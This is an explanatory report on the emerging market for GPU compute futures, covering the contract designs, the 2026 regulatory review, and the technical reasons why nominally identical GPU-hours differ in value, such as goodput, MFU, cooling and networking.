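# Making compute interchangeable and verifiable: the technical obstacles to a compute futures market

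## What is compute trading, and how far has it come?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of these companies rent it, usually by the hour. Compute trading includes both this rental business and the newer trade in contracts whose value depends on the rent in a later month. Such a contract could protect a company against a rise or fall in the rent. By early December 2026, four companies had announced plans to list such contracts in the United States and were waiting for regulatory clearance. A European venue had just begun trading them.

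### What companies rent, and from whom

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images and since adapted to the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia makes most of them. The plans for futures refer to Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, the later H200, and the newer B200 and B300 of the Blackwell generation.

Compute is usually rented by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Eight GPUs running for a day make 192 GPU-hours. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs at once. These GPUs must keep exchanging intermediate results, so providers connect them with a fast network into a cluster that can work on one job. Renters get remote access to machines in somebody else's data centre.

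The largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and rent out GPUs alongside many other services. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nscale, that mainly rent out GPUs. Both serve AI developers and firms that build products on AI models. Some hyperscalers also use compute themselves, so they may worry about high prices as well as low ones. Rental prices also matter to lenders, because a neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips repays the loan from its rental income.

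In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, distinguishes four ways of buying:

- **On-demand.** The buyer pays a posted hourly rate, starts when a machine is free and stops at will.
- **Spot.** The buyer takes spare capacity, normally at a lower and shifting rate, and the provider may reclaim the machine at short notice.
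- **Reserved.** The buyer secures a stated number of GPUs for a stated period, often months or a year, and pays whether or not it uses them.
- **Committed.** The buyer promises to take a volume, or spend a sum, over a long term, sometimes before the provider has built the data centre.

The word "spot" causes some confusion here because commodity traders use it for any sale with immediate delivery, which includes on-demand rentals.

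On-demand rates are the easiest to observe, but the CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private two-party agreements account for most of the economic value. Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes rental price indexes, likewise says that most of the trade is in bulk, reserved capacity under private contract.

Rents can move fast in either direction. New chips push rents down by making older ones less attractive, while shortages of memory, power and the chips themselves push rents up. On 26 May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the hourly rent of a Blackwell chip had doubled since February. The rent of the H100, an older chip, had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn, another index company. A futures market needs people to disagree about where rents will go, because for every firm that wants protection from a fall, someone else must be willing to take the other side.

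### How a futures contract would protect a company

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 H100s, has a loan to repay, and fears that rents will fall by next June. An AI company plans to rent 1,000 H100s that month and fears that rents will rise.

The two companies could sign a forward, a private agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date. A reservation that starts next June is in effect a forward. But they must find each other, each depends on the other's solvency, and neither can easily get out. A futures contract is a standardized forward that trades on an exchange, which sets every term except the price. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, takes a deposit from both, and collects losses as they arise. Either side can leave early by making the opposite trade.

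When the contract expires, the parties can settle it in one of two ways. In physical delivery, the seller gives the buyer access to GPUs. In cash settlement, the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and a published price, called the settlement index. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering the capacity raises infrastructure problems.

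Suppose the June futures price is $3.00 per GPU-hour. The cloud company sells futures on 730,000 GPU-hours, about a month's output of its 1,000 chips, and the AI company buys the same quantity. In June the index settles at $2.40. The cloud company can rent out its machines for only $2.40, but it gains $0.60 per GPU-hour on its futures, or $438,000, for a total of $3.00 per GPU-hour. The AI company loses $438,000 on its futures and rents at $2.40, so its cost also comes to $3.00. If the index had settled at $3.60, the cloud company would have lost $438,000 on its futures and the AI company would have gained it. Both would still have ended at $3.00, so each gives up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss. The AI company doesn't have to rent from this cloud company and can use any provider it likes.

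This works out exactly only if both companies rent at the index price. Let *F* be the futures price at which the cloud company sold, *I* the index at settlement and *P* the rent it actually receives. Its total income per GPU-hour is then

*P* + (*F* − *I*) = *F* + (*P* − *I*).

The last term is the basis, the gap between a firm's own price and the contract's index price. (Before expiry, traders measure it against the current futures price, which should approach the index as settlement nears.) If the cloud company's cluster has a slow network and fetches $2.10 while the index stands at $2.40, the basis is −$0.30. The company ends up with $2.70 instead of $3.00, a shortfall of $219,000. The company can allow for a constant basis when it decides what futures price to accept, but an unpredictable basis brings back part of the risk it was trying to shed.

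### The contracts that CME plans

CME Group, the Chicago company that runs several of the main US futures exchanges, plans to list two futures contracts, one for H100 GPUs and one for B200 GPUs. Both settle against indexes from Silicon Data, a firm that measures GPU prices and is backed by the trading company DRW. The terms below come from CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026).

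| Term | Specification |
|---|---|
| Underlying price | Silicon Data's H100 rental index (code GPU1) or its B200 rental index (code GPU2) |
| Contract size | 730 GPU-hours |
| Price quotation | US dollars and cents per GPU-hour |
| Smallest price move (tick) | $0.01 per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract |
| Settlement | Cash |
| Expiries | Monthly, for 36 consecutive months |
| End of trading | Last business day of the contract month |
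| Exchange | New York Mercantile Exchange, part of CME Group |

An average month has 730 hours, so one contract represents a month's rent of one chip, or $2,190 at $3.00 an hour. A company that wanted to cover 1,000 GPUs for a year would need 12,000 contracts, 1,000 for each month, and every one-cent move in the hourly price would shift $87,600 between it and the other side. The 36 expiries would in principle let the company fix a price almost three years ahead. It is uncertain whether anyone will quote a sensible price for a chip that far out, with new generations arriving in between.

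CME has set no rate of exchange between H100s and B200s, so their contracts are separate goods with separate prices. The indexes are also narrower than their names suggest. CME Group's product page, *Compute Futures*, describes them as measures of on-demand rental prices at neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers. A company that rents B200s from Microsoft on a one-year reservation and hedges with these futures would face basis risk, because the index tracks a different type of provider and a different type of rental.

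### From the first announcements to December 2026

The year's first plan came from a smaller firm, Architect Financial Technologies (2026). On 21 January 2026 it announced that, subject to regulatory approval, its exchange, AX, would "imminently" list futures on GPU rents and on the price of DRAM, a type of computer memory. Ornn would supply the indexes. The contracts were to be perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the price of such contracts near the index.

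The large exchanges followed in the spring. CME Group (2026) and Silicon Data presented their futures project on 12 May and planned to launch it later in the year. The same month, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, made a deal with Ornn and announced GPU futures.

People could already bet on GPU rents at Kalshi, a US prediction market. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes an event contract on whether the average hourly rent of an H200 over August would be above $5. On 6 August, the "yes" side cost 30 cents and would pay $1 if correct and nothing otherwise, which implies a rough market estimate of 30%. The contract is an awkward hedge because it pays the same whether the rent ends just over $5 or at $8. Trading was also small. Roberts cites figures from the research firm Allium that put Kalshi's volume at $4.4 million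 through 27 July, against $285,000 at its rival Polymarket. Allium also found that two days before a contract closed, the price on Kalshi typically still missed the final value by about 10%. Kalshi nevertheless used its trading to produce forward curves, which estimate the rent in later months. *Kalshi launches GPU compute forward curves to support AI risk management* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that these curves could serve as reference rates for private deals.

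On 11 August, CME Group (2026) announced that it planned to launch its compute futures on 5 October. A US exchange can normally list a new contract quickly, without formal approval, by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. But on 19 August the CFTC requested comment on, among other things, whether compute is uniform enough, and its prices reliable enough, to support futures. Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026) gives the deadline for replies as 20 October, 15 days after CME's planned launch.

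CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected, questioning why the company faced a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 21 August 2026). The CFTC then barred exchanges from listing compute derivatives until the comment period was over, and Kalshi withdrew its event contracts, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

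Nodal Exchange, which specialises in electricity derivatives, joined the field in September with a plan for futures on Compute Desk's indexes. Later that month, Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have its approval in time, and 5 October passed without a launch. The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). On 21 October, Hedgeweek still listed CME, ICE, Nodal and Architect as waiting. Brokers were preparing anyway. BGC Group, for example, had set up a division in June for the resale of compute and memory capacity.

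On 3 December, PM MTF Ltd, a trading venue supervised by the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission, listed the first compute futures on a regulated European venue. The four contracts, for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, trade in US dollars, expire quarterly and settle in cash against Compute Desk's indexes. Only professional participants admitted as members of the venue can trade them. Perpetuals.com, which runs the venue's technology, explained in *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) that each index estimates the US rent for one year of reserved capacity. CME's indexes measure on-demand rent, so H100 futures in Cyprus and Chicago would price different things.

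None of the companies involved published a trading volume with the launch. Perpetuals.com takes a share of the venue's trading fees above an annual threshold, and had earned nothing from this arrangement on compute futures. The listing shows that a venue under EU rules can offer the contract, but it is unclear whether a company with thousands of GPUs to hedge could find enough counterparties there. In the United States, the CFTC's review of the CME contracts runs through 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (Perpetuals.com, 2026). Unless the CFTC finishes early, CME will miss the 2026 launch it was still advertising in mid-November.

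Physical delivery is still further off, though at least one company is preparing for it. Compute Desk raised $45 million in November, partly to develop delivery technology (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

### Two separate problems

The CFTC's caution goes beyond legal procedure. Its preliminary view is that compute may still lack some of the usual properties of a commodity with a futures market, including fungibility, which means that a buyer does not care which unit arrives. Two difficulties underlie this concern, and they are easy to confuse.

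One question is whether units of compute are the same. An hour on an H100 in a large, well-connected cluster and an hour on a standalone H100 both count as one GPU-hour, but the standalone hour is of little use to a company training a large model. Markets usually handle such differences by setting a grade, a written standard of quality, and treating all units that meet it as equal.

The other obstacle is verifying what compute was delivered. A renter works through a remote connection and sees largely what the provider's software reports, so it may not be able to confirm easily which chip did the work or whether it had the whole chip to itself. The remedy is a test or proof that the buyer can check without trusting the seller.

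Either difficulty can exist without the other. If two clusters differ in speed by a known 10%, the buyer and seller can agree on a discount. Or a provider may deliver exactly the promised hours, but the customer has no affordable way to confirm it and so offers less than the hours are worth.

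## Why would a futures market need interchangeable and verifiable units?

A company can rent GPUs today without interchangeable or verifiable units. It can ask the provider about the network, run a trial job, negotiate a price with the provider and go elsewhere if the cluster performs poorly. A trader on an exchange can't do any of this, because the other party is a stranger and the exchange has already fixed every term except the price. The contract must therefore specify from the start everything the company would have found out or negotiated for itself.

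### Why the contracts must be identical

In its request for comment, the CFTC quotes the US Supreme Court's account of how exchanges came to trade standardized contracts, from *Merrill Lynch v. Curran* (1982). Nineteenth-century traders wrote standard terms for quantity, quality, delivery and payment, until "the only variable was price". The court distinguished between the grain, which was fungible, and the contracts, which also had to be fungible for an active market to develop.

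Identical contracts let traders exit their positions before delivery. Suppose a cloud company sells a June contract to an AI developer and changes its mind in April. It can buy a June contract from anyone, and the clearing house cancels one against the other. This works only if both contracts have the same terms. If the first covers H100s in Texas on a fast network and the second covers H100s in Norway on a slow one, the clearing house can't cancel them, and the company has two open positions.

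Standard terms also concentrate orders in fewer contracts. An exchange that let traders choose among four chip models, three regions, three types of network and four rental lengths would have 144 kinds of contract and, with 36 monthly expiries, 5,184 separate prices, compared with 72 in CME's plan. With so many contracts, a hedger might wait days for someone who wanted the same combination, and a dealer who stepped in would charge for the risk of being stuck with the position. *Contract Market Viability* (Rausser and Bryant, 2004) begins its list of conditions for a workable contract with a precisely defined underlying value that the industry accepts as a benchmark.

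An exchange can make contracts identical by leaving out most of the differences between GPU-hours. The GPUs themselves still differ, which starts to matter when the contract has to connect with real compute.

### What ties the futures price to the rent

A futures price stays near the cash price because people can profit from a gap between them, not because the contract's terms are standard. The agricultural economists Wisner and Skadberg explain that if futures for farm goods are well above the cash price at expiry, firms sell futures, buy the goods and deliver them.

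For example, a June compute future might trade at $3.30 per GPU-hour just before June, while capacity for the month rents at $3.00. A trader could sell one contract of 730 GPU-hours, reserve a GPU for June and pass the access to the buyer, for a profit of $219. Other traders would do the same. Their selling would lower the futures price and their reservations would raise the rent until the gap was too small to be worth trading. If the future had traded at $2.70, AI companies would have bought it and taken delivery instead of renting at $3.00.

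Wheat's futures price has a second link to today's price, because the owner can store wheat until the delivery month. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so today's rental price is only a loose guide to next June's, and the trader must find capacity for June. Electricity has the same drawback, as the CFTC notes, but still has a futures market.

The $219 depends on a defined unit. The trader has to know which GPUs the contract accepts, and a third party must be able to verify whether the buyer received one. If the buyer can reject the GPU because its network is too slow, or claim that it never worked properly, the trader won't trade on small price gaps, and the futures price can drift.

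A well-defined unit doesn't guarantee that a futures market will work. Grain has well-established grades, and sellers of Chicago grain futures could deliver it. Yet market participants complained, at a CFTC forum in April 2008 and elsewhere, that the futures prices had been artificially high since autumn 2006, according to the farm-economics magazine Choices. In *Futures Market Failure*, Garcia and Irwin (2011) traced the problem to a mismatch between the cost of storing grain and the cost of holding the paper that represented it in delivery.

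With cash settlement, the exchange pays out against an index and no compute is delivered. The final futures price must match the index, even if the index is badly wrong. The main risk becomes that the index does not track the rents companies pay. CFTC guidance warns that a cash-settled contract loses much of its use for hedging if its settlement price is not a reliable indicator of the good's value. The agency's preliminary view is that compute needs standards both for the index and for what a seller may deliver.

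### What happens when the grade is loose

Suppose a contract specifies only one hour on an H100. An hour in a well-run cluster is worth $3.00, and an hour on a poorly connected machine is worth $2.20. Everyone can tell them apart, but either one satisfies the contract. A seller who had agreed to $3.00 would deliver the $2.20 hour and keep the difference. Buyers expect this, so they offer $2.20. The contract's price is then set by the worst H100s that its wording allows, which traders call the cheapest to deliver.

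Exchanges often respond with premiums and discounts for different grades. Let *P*ᵢ be the market price of grade *i*, and *d*ᵢ the premium that the contract adds for it, negative if it is a discount. At expiry the futures price tends towards

*F* = the lowest value of (*P*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) among the grades that the contract accepts.

With a discount of 80 cents on the poorer hour, both grades have an adjusted price of $3.00, and the seller has no reason to prefer one. With a discount of only 50 cents, the poorer hour's adjusted price is $2.20 + $0.50 = $2.70. The future then settles at $2.70, which is the price of neither grade, and sellers deliver only the poorer hours. An exchange can handle a stable quality gap, but if the gap changes with every shortage and every new chip, a fixed discount will usually be wrong.

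Accepting only the better hour would narrow the grade and leave fewer units to deliver. Someone who has bought many futures and also controls those units could then charge the sellers high prices for them, which is known as a corner or squeeze. Rausser and Bryant explain that exchanges commonly admit off-standard grades to prevent this. Compute looks exposed to it. *Compute as a Commodity*, an undated essay from the investment firm Variant, puts the four largest hyperscalers' share of H100s at about 69%.

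A badly defined grade can hurt either buyers or sellers. In *Why Does Futures Trading Succeed or Fail*, Gray (1966) suspected that a lard contract had favoured sellers, who used the advantage until they had scared buyers away. He thought the Minneapolis wheat contract had favoured buyers, because its price was for wheat of ordinary protein content and the wheat available for delivery was almost always better.

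Now suppose that buyers cannot tell the two kinds of hour apart. If half the hours on offer are good, an average hour is worth $2.60, and a sensible buyer offers no more than that. But the owner of a good cluster has regular customers who know its quality and pay $3.00, so the owner withdraws from this market. Only the poor hours are left, and buyers lower their offers to $2.20. Companies that still want good compute can no longer find it here. Economists call this adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars.

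How far this goes depends on what else the owners of good hours could do with them. If a share *q* of the hours is good, buyers will offer up to $2.20 + $0.80*q*. An owner who would accept $2.80 stays only while at least 75% of the hours are good. If the machines would otherwise sit idle, the same owner might accept $2.50, and then 37.5% is enough. A glut of GPUs could therefore keep good hours on the market for a while, but owners would withdraw them in the next shortage.

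A written grade alone does not prevent adverse selection, because the owner of a poor cluster can claim to meet it. Buyers also need a way to test clusters against the grade. In private rentals, a provider's reputation partly substitutes for a test. A buyer who takes delivery through an exchange normally can't choose the seller, so reputation protects the buyer less. The exchange could admit only providers it has inspected, but each provider it turns away would again shrink the deliverable supply.

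### CoreWeave's objection, and a reply

Some people in the business think these difficulties rule out a compute market for now. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, traded natural gas, electricity and farm products for more than a decade before he rented out GPUs. In *How CoreWeave Sees the Market for Compute Right Now*, a June 2026 episode of the Odd Lots podcast, he said compute would not have a liquid market in the short term but might in the long term.

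McBee's reason was that compute is not fungible. Gold is defined by its chemical composition, whereas an H100 in one cloud does not perform like an H100 in another. He pointed to two measures, goodput and model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Goodput is the share of rented time in which a cluster does work that is kept, after failures and restarts. MFU is the useful arithmetic a model performs while the job is running, as a share of the chip's rated maximum. CoreWeave builds to Nvidia's reference design, which McBee called a bare minimum. He said the rest depends on how a company operates the machines, for example whether it can predict that a GPU is about to fail and replace it before the customer loses time.

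He also thinks the trend is in the wrong direction. The racks for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, were fairly simple and air-cooled, but the Blackwell systems that followed are far more complex. He sees no real path for compute to become a commodity until GPUs become easier to operate. Size matters too, because only a handful of sites can offer hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while even a hobbyist can easily find a few.

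Dave Friedman, in *Can Compute Commoditize if it's Not Fungible?*, replies that commodity markets have never required sameness. Electricity is worth different amounts at different points on the grid and at different hours. Natural gas has a reference price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, and a whole family of contracts on the difference between that price and the price elsewhere. A market needs a standard reference, Friedman argues, and a basis that traders price separately. On this reading Nvidia's reference design is the grade, and the differences in goodput and MFU are the basis. (He also thinks that CoreWeave has a commercial interest in calling its product special.)

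Friedman splits fungibility into layers. He considers the physical layer (the chip, network and cooling) largely standard already, but not the operational layer, including goodput and recovery from failures, or the contractual layer of duration, priority and service guarantees. He also concedes to McBee that compute has no settled equivalent to the pipes and storage for gas or the centrally dispatched grid for power, which make scattered prices converge. He therefore expects the first product to be a cash-settled reference price, with wide and messy spreads around it.

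Gray had made much the same case sixty years earlier. He thought people overemphasised sameness, because a firm that deals only in other grades can still use a futures contract if their values keep a predictable relationship to that of the contract's grade. For example, a supermarket chain that buys only the best beef can still hedge with a contract on the grade below.

Friedman is right that differences in quality do not by themselves rule out a market, but his comparison with gas assumes that traders can see the basis. Gas has quoted prices at both ends of a pipeline, so anyone can calculate the difference, and the cost of moving gas limits how large it can get. The basis between two cloud operators has no such limit. Much of it also depends on goodput, which the operator is best placed to measure and has a strong incentive to overstate. This makes the basis hard to price, because nobody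 outside the company can check it.

### Delivery, indexes and hedges need different amounts of sameness

McBee and Friedman disagree less than it seems when each claim is applied to a particular use. Delivery is the most demanding use because the buyer has to run a real job on the compute they receive. A large training job needs a suitable cluster, and a discount can't make up for receiving 1,000 scattered GPUs instead. A delivery contract would therefore have to specify the kind of cluster or cover only small jobs that any sound machine can run. It would also need a test that settles disputes quickly. McBee's comparison with gold is most persuasive for this use.

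An index can include more variety, since nobody has to use the average GPU-hour, but a changing mix can distort it. Suppose an index averages all the H100 rentals it can find, including the $3.00 and $2.20 hours from before. With equal numbers of each, the index is $2.60. If the next month's sample contains three $2.20 hours for every $3.00 hour, it falls to $2.40, although no provider has changed a price. On the 730,000 GPU-hours of a 1,000-chip company, that error would move $146,000 from one side of the trade to the other. The publisher must therefore sort rentals by quality, or correct for it, and needs some assurance that the information used to do so is accurate. If a provider rents out part of a chip and reports the price as that of a whole one, the error enters the index.

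Hedging requires the least interchangeability, because a company can allow for a constant basis (the difference between its own rental price and the futures price). It can also hedge one chip with a contract on another if their rents move together. The buyer of a cash-settled future receives no GPUs under the contract, so it has none to verify there. It still has to check the hardware it rents elsewhere. If a provider quietly supplies less than it promised, the buyer pays more per unit of compute, and the future won't compensate it for the difference.

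For hedgers, then, the argument depends on whether the premium for a good operator is steady. McBee's account of increasingly complicated machines gives some reason to expect the premium to change, since each generation would give skilled operators a new lead and the others a chance to catch up. Neither he nor Friedman gives figures for how much it has changed so far.

### Perhaps too few companies want to hedge

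A rival explanation for the slow start is that compute futures would struggle even with perfect grades, as most new futures contracts do. Rausser and Bryant cite a count by Silber in which fewer than a third of the contracts launched between 1960 and 1977 were trading at least 10,000 lots a year three years after launch.

In *Futures markets* (1984), the economist Dennis Carlton studied why some futures markets succeed. The CFTC cites his work in explaining its doubts about compute. According to Rausser and Bryant, his conditions for success are that the price is uncertain, the total value of transactions is large, and governments do not heavily influence the price. The industry should also have many firms and little vertical integration, meaning that few firms both produce the good and use it themselves.

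Compute easily meets some of these conditions. Rents are volatile, and the United States has no price-support scheme for GPUs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends improving the financial market for compute. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the world's installed compute yields services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, but that includes chips that owners keep for their own models, which generate no rental to hedge.

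Industry structure is the weak point. Variant scores compute on five conditions and fails it on two, because supply is concentrated and there is no standard unit. If a few large suppliers can set rental prices, traders have little to discover. CME chose an index that excludes hyperscalers, but this avoids only part of the problem, because a hyperscaler that releases spare capacity can still lower the prices its smaller rivals can charge. Variant passes compute on delivery, citing brokers and price feeds, but admits that people coordinate much of this trade in group chats. Friedman's concession about convergence seems more accurate.

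Research on farm commodities also finds that demand matters at least as much as homogeneity. Brorsen and Fofana (2001), in *Success and Failure of Agricultural Futures Contracts*, had experts rate commodities on homogeneity and other traits, and found that an active cash market alone perfectly predicted which ones had futures. Bekkerman and Tejeda (2013), in *Revisiting the Determinants of Futures Contracts*, compared 21 commodities over 2007–2012. Homogeneity helped predict success, but the size of the cash market and the availability of other hedges mattered most. Neither result rules out a need for grades, because a good that buyers cannot compare is unlikely to develop a large, active cash market.

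Bekkerman and Tejeda's main case shows that a futures contract can meet the usual conditions for success and still fail. In April 2010 CME launched a future on distillers' dried grains, an animal feed left over from making ethanol, and within four months trading had almost stopped. Their model predicted success from the usual factors, and predicted failure only when it included the inactive market in ethanol futures, which the same producers would have used alongside the new contract. A contract can also lack users because a good substitute exists. According to Variant, jet fuel futures never caught on because crude oil contracts already served the purpose.

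Compute buyers also have alternatives to futures. McBee said that CoreWeave's typical contract had lengthened from three years to four and then to five. Joe Weisenthal, one of the podcast's hosts, wondered why anyone with such a contract would need tradable compute. Hyperscalers that own their chips have another form of protection against changing rents. Smaller firms are the most exposed. Variant argues that they lack the bargaining power to get good long-term terms and the capital to build for themselves.

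Many buyers also cannot predict how much compute they will use. Suppose a company buys futures at $3.00 for 1,000 GPUs and then needs only 300. If the index settles at $2.40, it loses $438,000 on the futures and saves only $131,400 on its rent. Such a company may prefer to pay the going rent and switch providers if one becomes too expensive. This argument is weaker for the biggest AI developers, which have to forecast their needs years ahead to build data centres.

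Owners and their lenders have a clearer reason to hedge, since they will have chips to rent out after today's contracts end. If they want to sell futures and few users want to buy, speculators must take the other side. Gray thought that several markets in milling by-products had failed mainly because they lacked speculators. Speculators will want to know exactly what they are buying.

The long contracts fit both explanations. A company may sign for five years because it is content with a fixed price and has no use for futures, or because it needs a particular cluster from an operator it trusts and no standard contract offers one. Private hedges would be better evidence. If companies were already paying dealers for cash-settled protection on custom terms, that would suggest that demand exists but a standard unit is missing. Variant says most trading happens in such private channels, but the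 volume is still thin.

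## Why do two hours on the same model of GPU differ in value?

McBee and Friedman agree that an H100 can be worth more in one cloud than in another, but they left open how much more. That depends heavily on the job. Almost all the differences between clouds affect a training run on thousands of GPUs, but few affect a small model answering questions on one server of eight GPUs.

### Measuring useful work

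Goodput is the share of rented time spent on useful work. If a company rents a cluster for 100 hours and loses 5 of them to a failure, goodput is 95%. Those 5 hours include waiting for a repair, restarting the job, and repeating any unsaved work.

MFU covers the speed of the job while it is running:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of GPUs × rated operations per second of each GPU).

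Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in the model. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 180 billion operations per token. An H100's rated maximum, at a precision common in training, is about 990 trillion operations a second, so 1,024 of them could in theory process 5.6 million tokens a second. If they actually process 2.25 million, their model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 40%. Large training runs stay well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for their own memory and for one another.

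Dividing the rent by goodput and MFU gives the price of an hour of useful work at the chip's full rated speed. The table compares two imaginary clusters of 1,024 H100s, each training the 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU-hour | $2.50 | $2.20 |
| Goodput | 95% | 80% |
| MFU | 40% | 36% |
| Rent ÷ (goodput × MFU) | $6.58 | $7.64 |
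| Total rent for the training run | $665,000 | $772,000 |
| Duration | 10.8 days | 14.3 days |

Cluster B's listed rent is 12% lower, but each unit of useful work there costs 16% more. The rent would have to be below $1.89 for Cluster B to be the better deal.

Providers advertise these measures. In November 2025, CoreWeave claimed 96% goodput and up to 20% higher MFU for its customers. But goodput has no standard definition. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, defines it as the useful work users can do on a cluster. *CoreWeave and the Integration of AI Infrastructure* (Bajarin, 2025) defines it by the time the hardware spends training rather than waiting for data or recovering from failures. If slow storage keeps the GPUs waiting, one provider might record the delay as lower goodput and another as lower MFU.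 A buyer who multiplies the two figures could then count the same loss twice, or miss it.

The renter's own choices also affect both measures. Inefficient code lowers MFU on any cluster, and a job that rarely saves its progress loses more in each failure. A fair comparison therefore requires running the same job on both clusters. CoreWeave's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* describes a test that could serve as a template. It used a 30-billion-parameter model, a public dataset and up to 1,024 H100s, and measured MFU and time between failures over six weeks. CoreWeave ran the test on its own infrastructure, so a buyer would want results from the same test on competitors' clusters.

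### The chip and its cooling

The name "H100" covers more than one product. Modal, a company that rents GPUs from four large clouds and runs customers' programs on them, compared an H100 in the SXM format with an H100 NVL, which plugs into a standard PCIe slot. Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, report 678 trillion operations a second for the SXM version and 405 trillion for the NVL, or 40% less. But the NVL's server copied data from ordinary memory to the GPU almost three times as fast.

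Chips of the same version also differ. *GEM* (2026) explains that manufacturing differences let some run at higher clock speeds than others. Each GPU also continually adjusts its speed to stay within power and temperature limits, so a chip in a warm part of a server may run slower than its neighbour on identical work.

An early survey, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), covered more than 90% of the GPUs at five US computing centres. Performance varied by 8% on average, and by 22% at most, among nominally identical GPUs in the same cluster. Some outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

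*PRISM* (2025) tested chips closer to those in the planned futures. It measured more than 20,000 GPUs in working clusters, from the older V100 to the H200, on matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. Speeds differed between GPUs by 1.64% to 14.04%. A typical GPU also varied by 0.98% to 6.46% from one run to the next. Heat limits accounted for 76% of the changes in clock speed. Because *PRISM* measured single operations and the 2022 figures come from whole applications, comparing them does not show whether the variation has shrunk.

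Poor cooling can have a much larger effect. Belotti and Chang found that one cloud ran its H100s too hot for a few months in 2025. Some reached 94°C, and at that temperature they delivered about half their peak performance. But *Lit Silicon* (2025) cites losses from overheating of more than 50% in small test programs and only 3–4% in larger ones. A grade based on a small test program could therefore greatly understate a warm cluster's value to its users.

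Silicon Data, whose indexes CME plans to use, has reported a 38% spread within one chip model. A spread that wide can't be attributed to the chip alone, because rented GPUs also differ in their servers, cooling and software. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026), which discusses a separate Silicon Data study, concludes that the system around the GPU now matters more than the GPU.

Slow GPUs do the most harm to large jobs. In a typical training run, the GPUs work in step, so all of them wait for the slowest. If 1% of GPUs are slow, a random server of eight has about an 8% chance of containing one, while a cluster of 1,000 almost certainly does. Slow GPUs affect inference (running a finished model for users) less when each server works alone. Inference can still suffer on busy servers. *GEM* found that the performance gap between GPUs in one server widened as they processed more requests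 together.

The same GPUs tend to stay slow, so *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) treats finding them as a one-time task, though a considerable one with thousands of GPUs. The operator can then repair the slow chips or group them for jobs that need less speed.

### The server and the network

Every GPU depends on a host processor, an ordinary computer chip that prepares its data and sends it instructions. In *NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud*, Nvidia writes that its partners' clusters routinely train models 8% to 12% slower than its reference design despite identical hardware, and attributes the gaps largely to settings.

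In one case, a cluster of H100s trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 12% slower than the reference. The host processors ran at 3.0 GHz instead of the 3.8 GHz they could reach, because a power setting kept idle parts of the processor drawing electricity. The provider's background programs were also competing with the training job. After engineers fixed both problems, the gap shrank to 3%.

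Another cluster, of newer GB200s, ran jobs inside virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that let a provider divide up and manage its hardware. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, took 12–14% longer per training step there than on the reference system. Models that use all their parts for every token, such as Llama 3 70B, ran within 3% of the reference. The mixture-of-experts model was slower because it runs as many small GPU tasks, each of which requires work by the host. The right discount for the cluster therefore depended on the model being trained, until a change to the virtual-machine software brought the mixture-of-experts model within Nvidia's tolerance too.

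That repair weakens an argument for specialist providers. Bajarin argues that hyperscalers lose performance by using virtual machines and general-purpose networks, whereas CoreWeave designs its systems for AI. But if a software change can remove most of a performance gap, the gap may depend more on the operator's skill than on the type of company, and it may not last.

Differences between host machines also affect small jobs. Belotti and Chang found that one cloud's H100s did 50% worse at generating images than those of two others, though they give no cause. *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022) describes two systems that have A100 GPUs but different host processors. The number of jobs users had to run at once to get the most from each GPU differed greatly between the two systems.

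The network mainly affects jobs that span several servers. In another of Nvidia's cases, training on 512 GPUs ran 31% below the reference although single servers looked healthy, so a buyer who tested only one server would have missed the problem. GPUs were waiting for results from other servers, and the main fix was to let each connection use more parallel channels.

Nanos and colleagues assume that most cluster networks perform about equally well after tuning, but customers of Amazon's cloud told them that tuning could take several engineers weeks or months. Tuning cannot help when GPUs are scattered, so cluster size remains a separate feature of the product.

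### Failures and repair times

Suppose a job uses *N* GPUs, each GPU fails on average once in *M* hours, and each failure costs the whole job *L* hours. Then, as long as the losses are small,

goodput ≈ 1 − (*N* × *L* ÷ *M*).

*L* includes the time it takes to notice the failure, the time needed to restart the job, and the work lost since the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy from which the job can restart. On average, the lost work amounts to half the interval between checkpoints. If the provider has no spare machine ready, *L* also includes the repair time.

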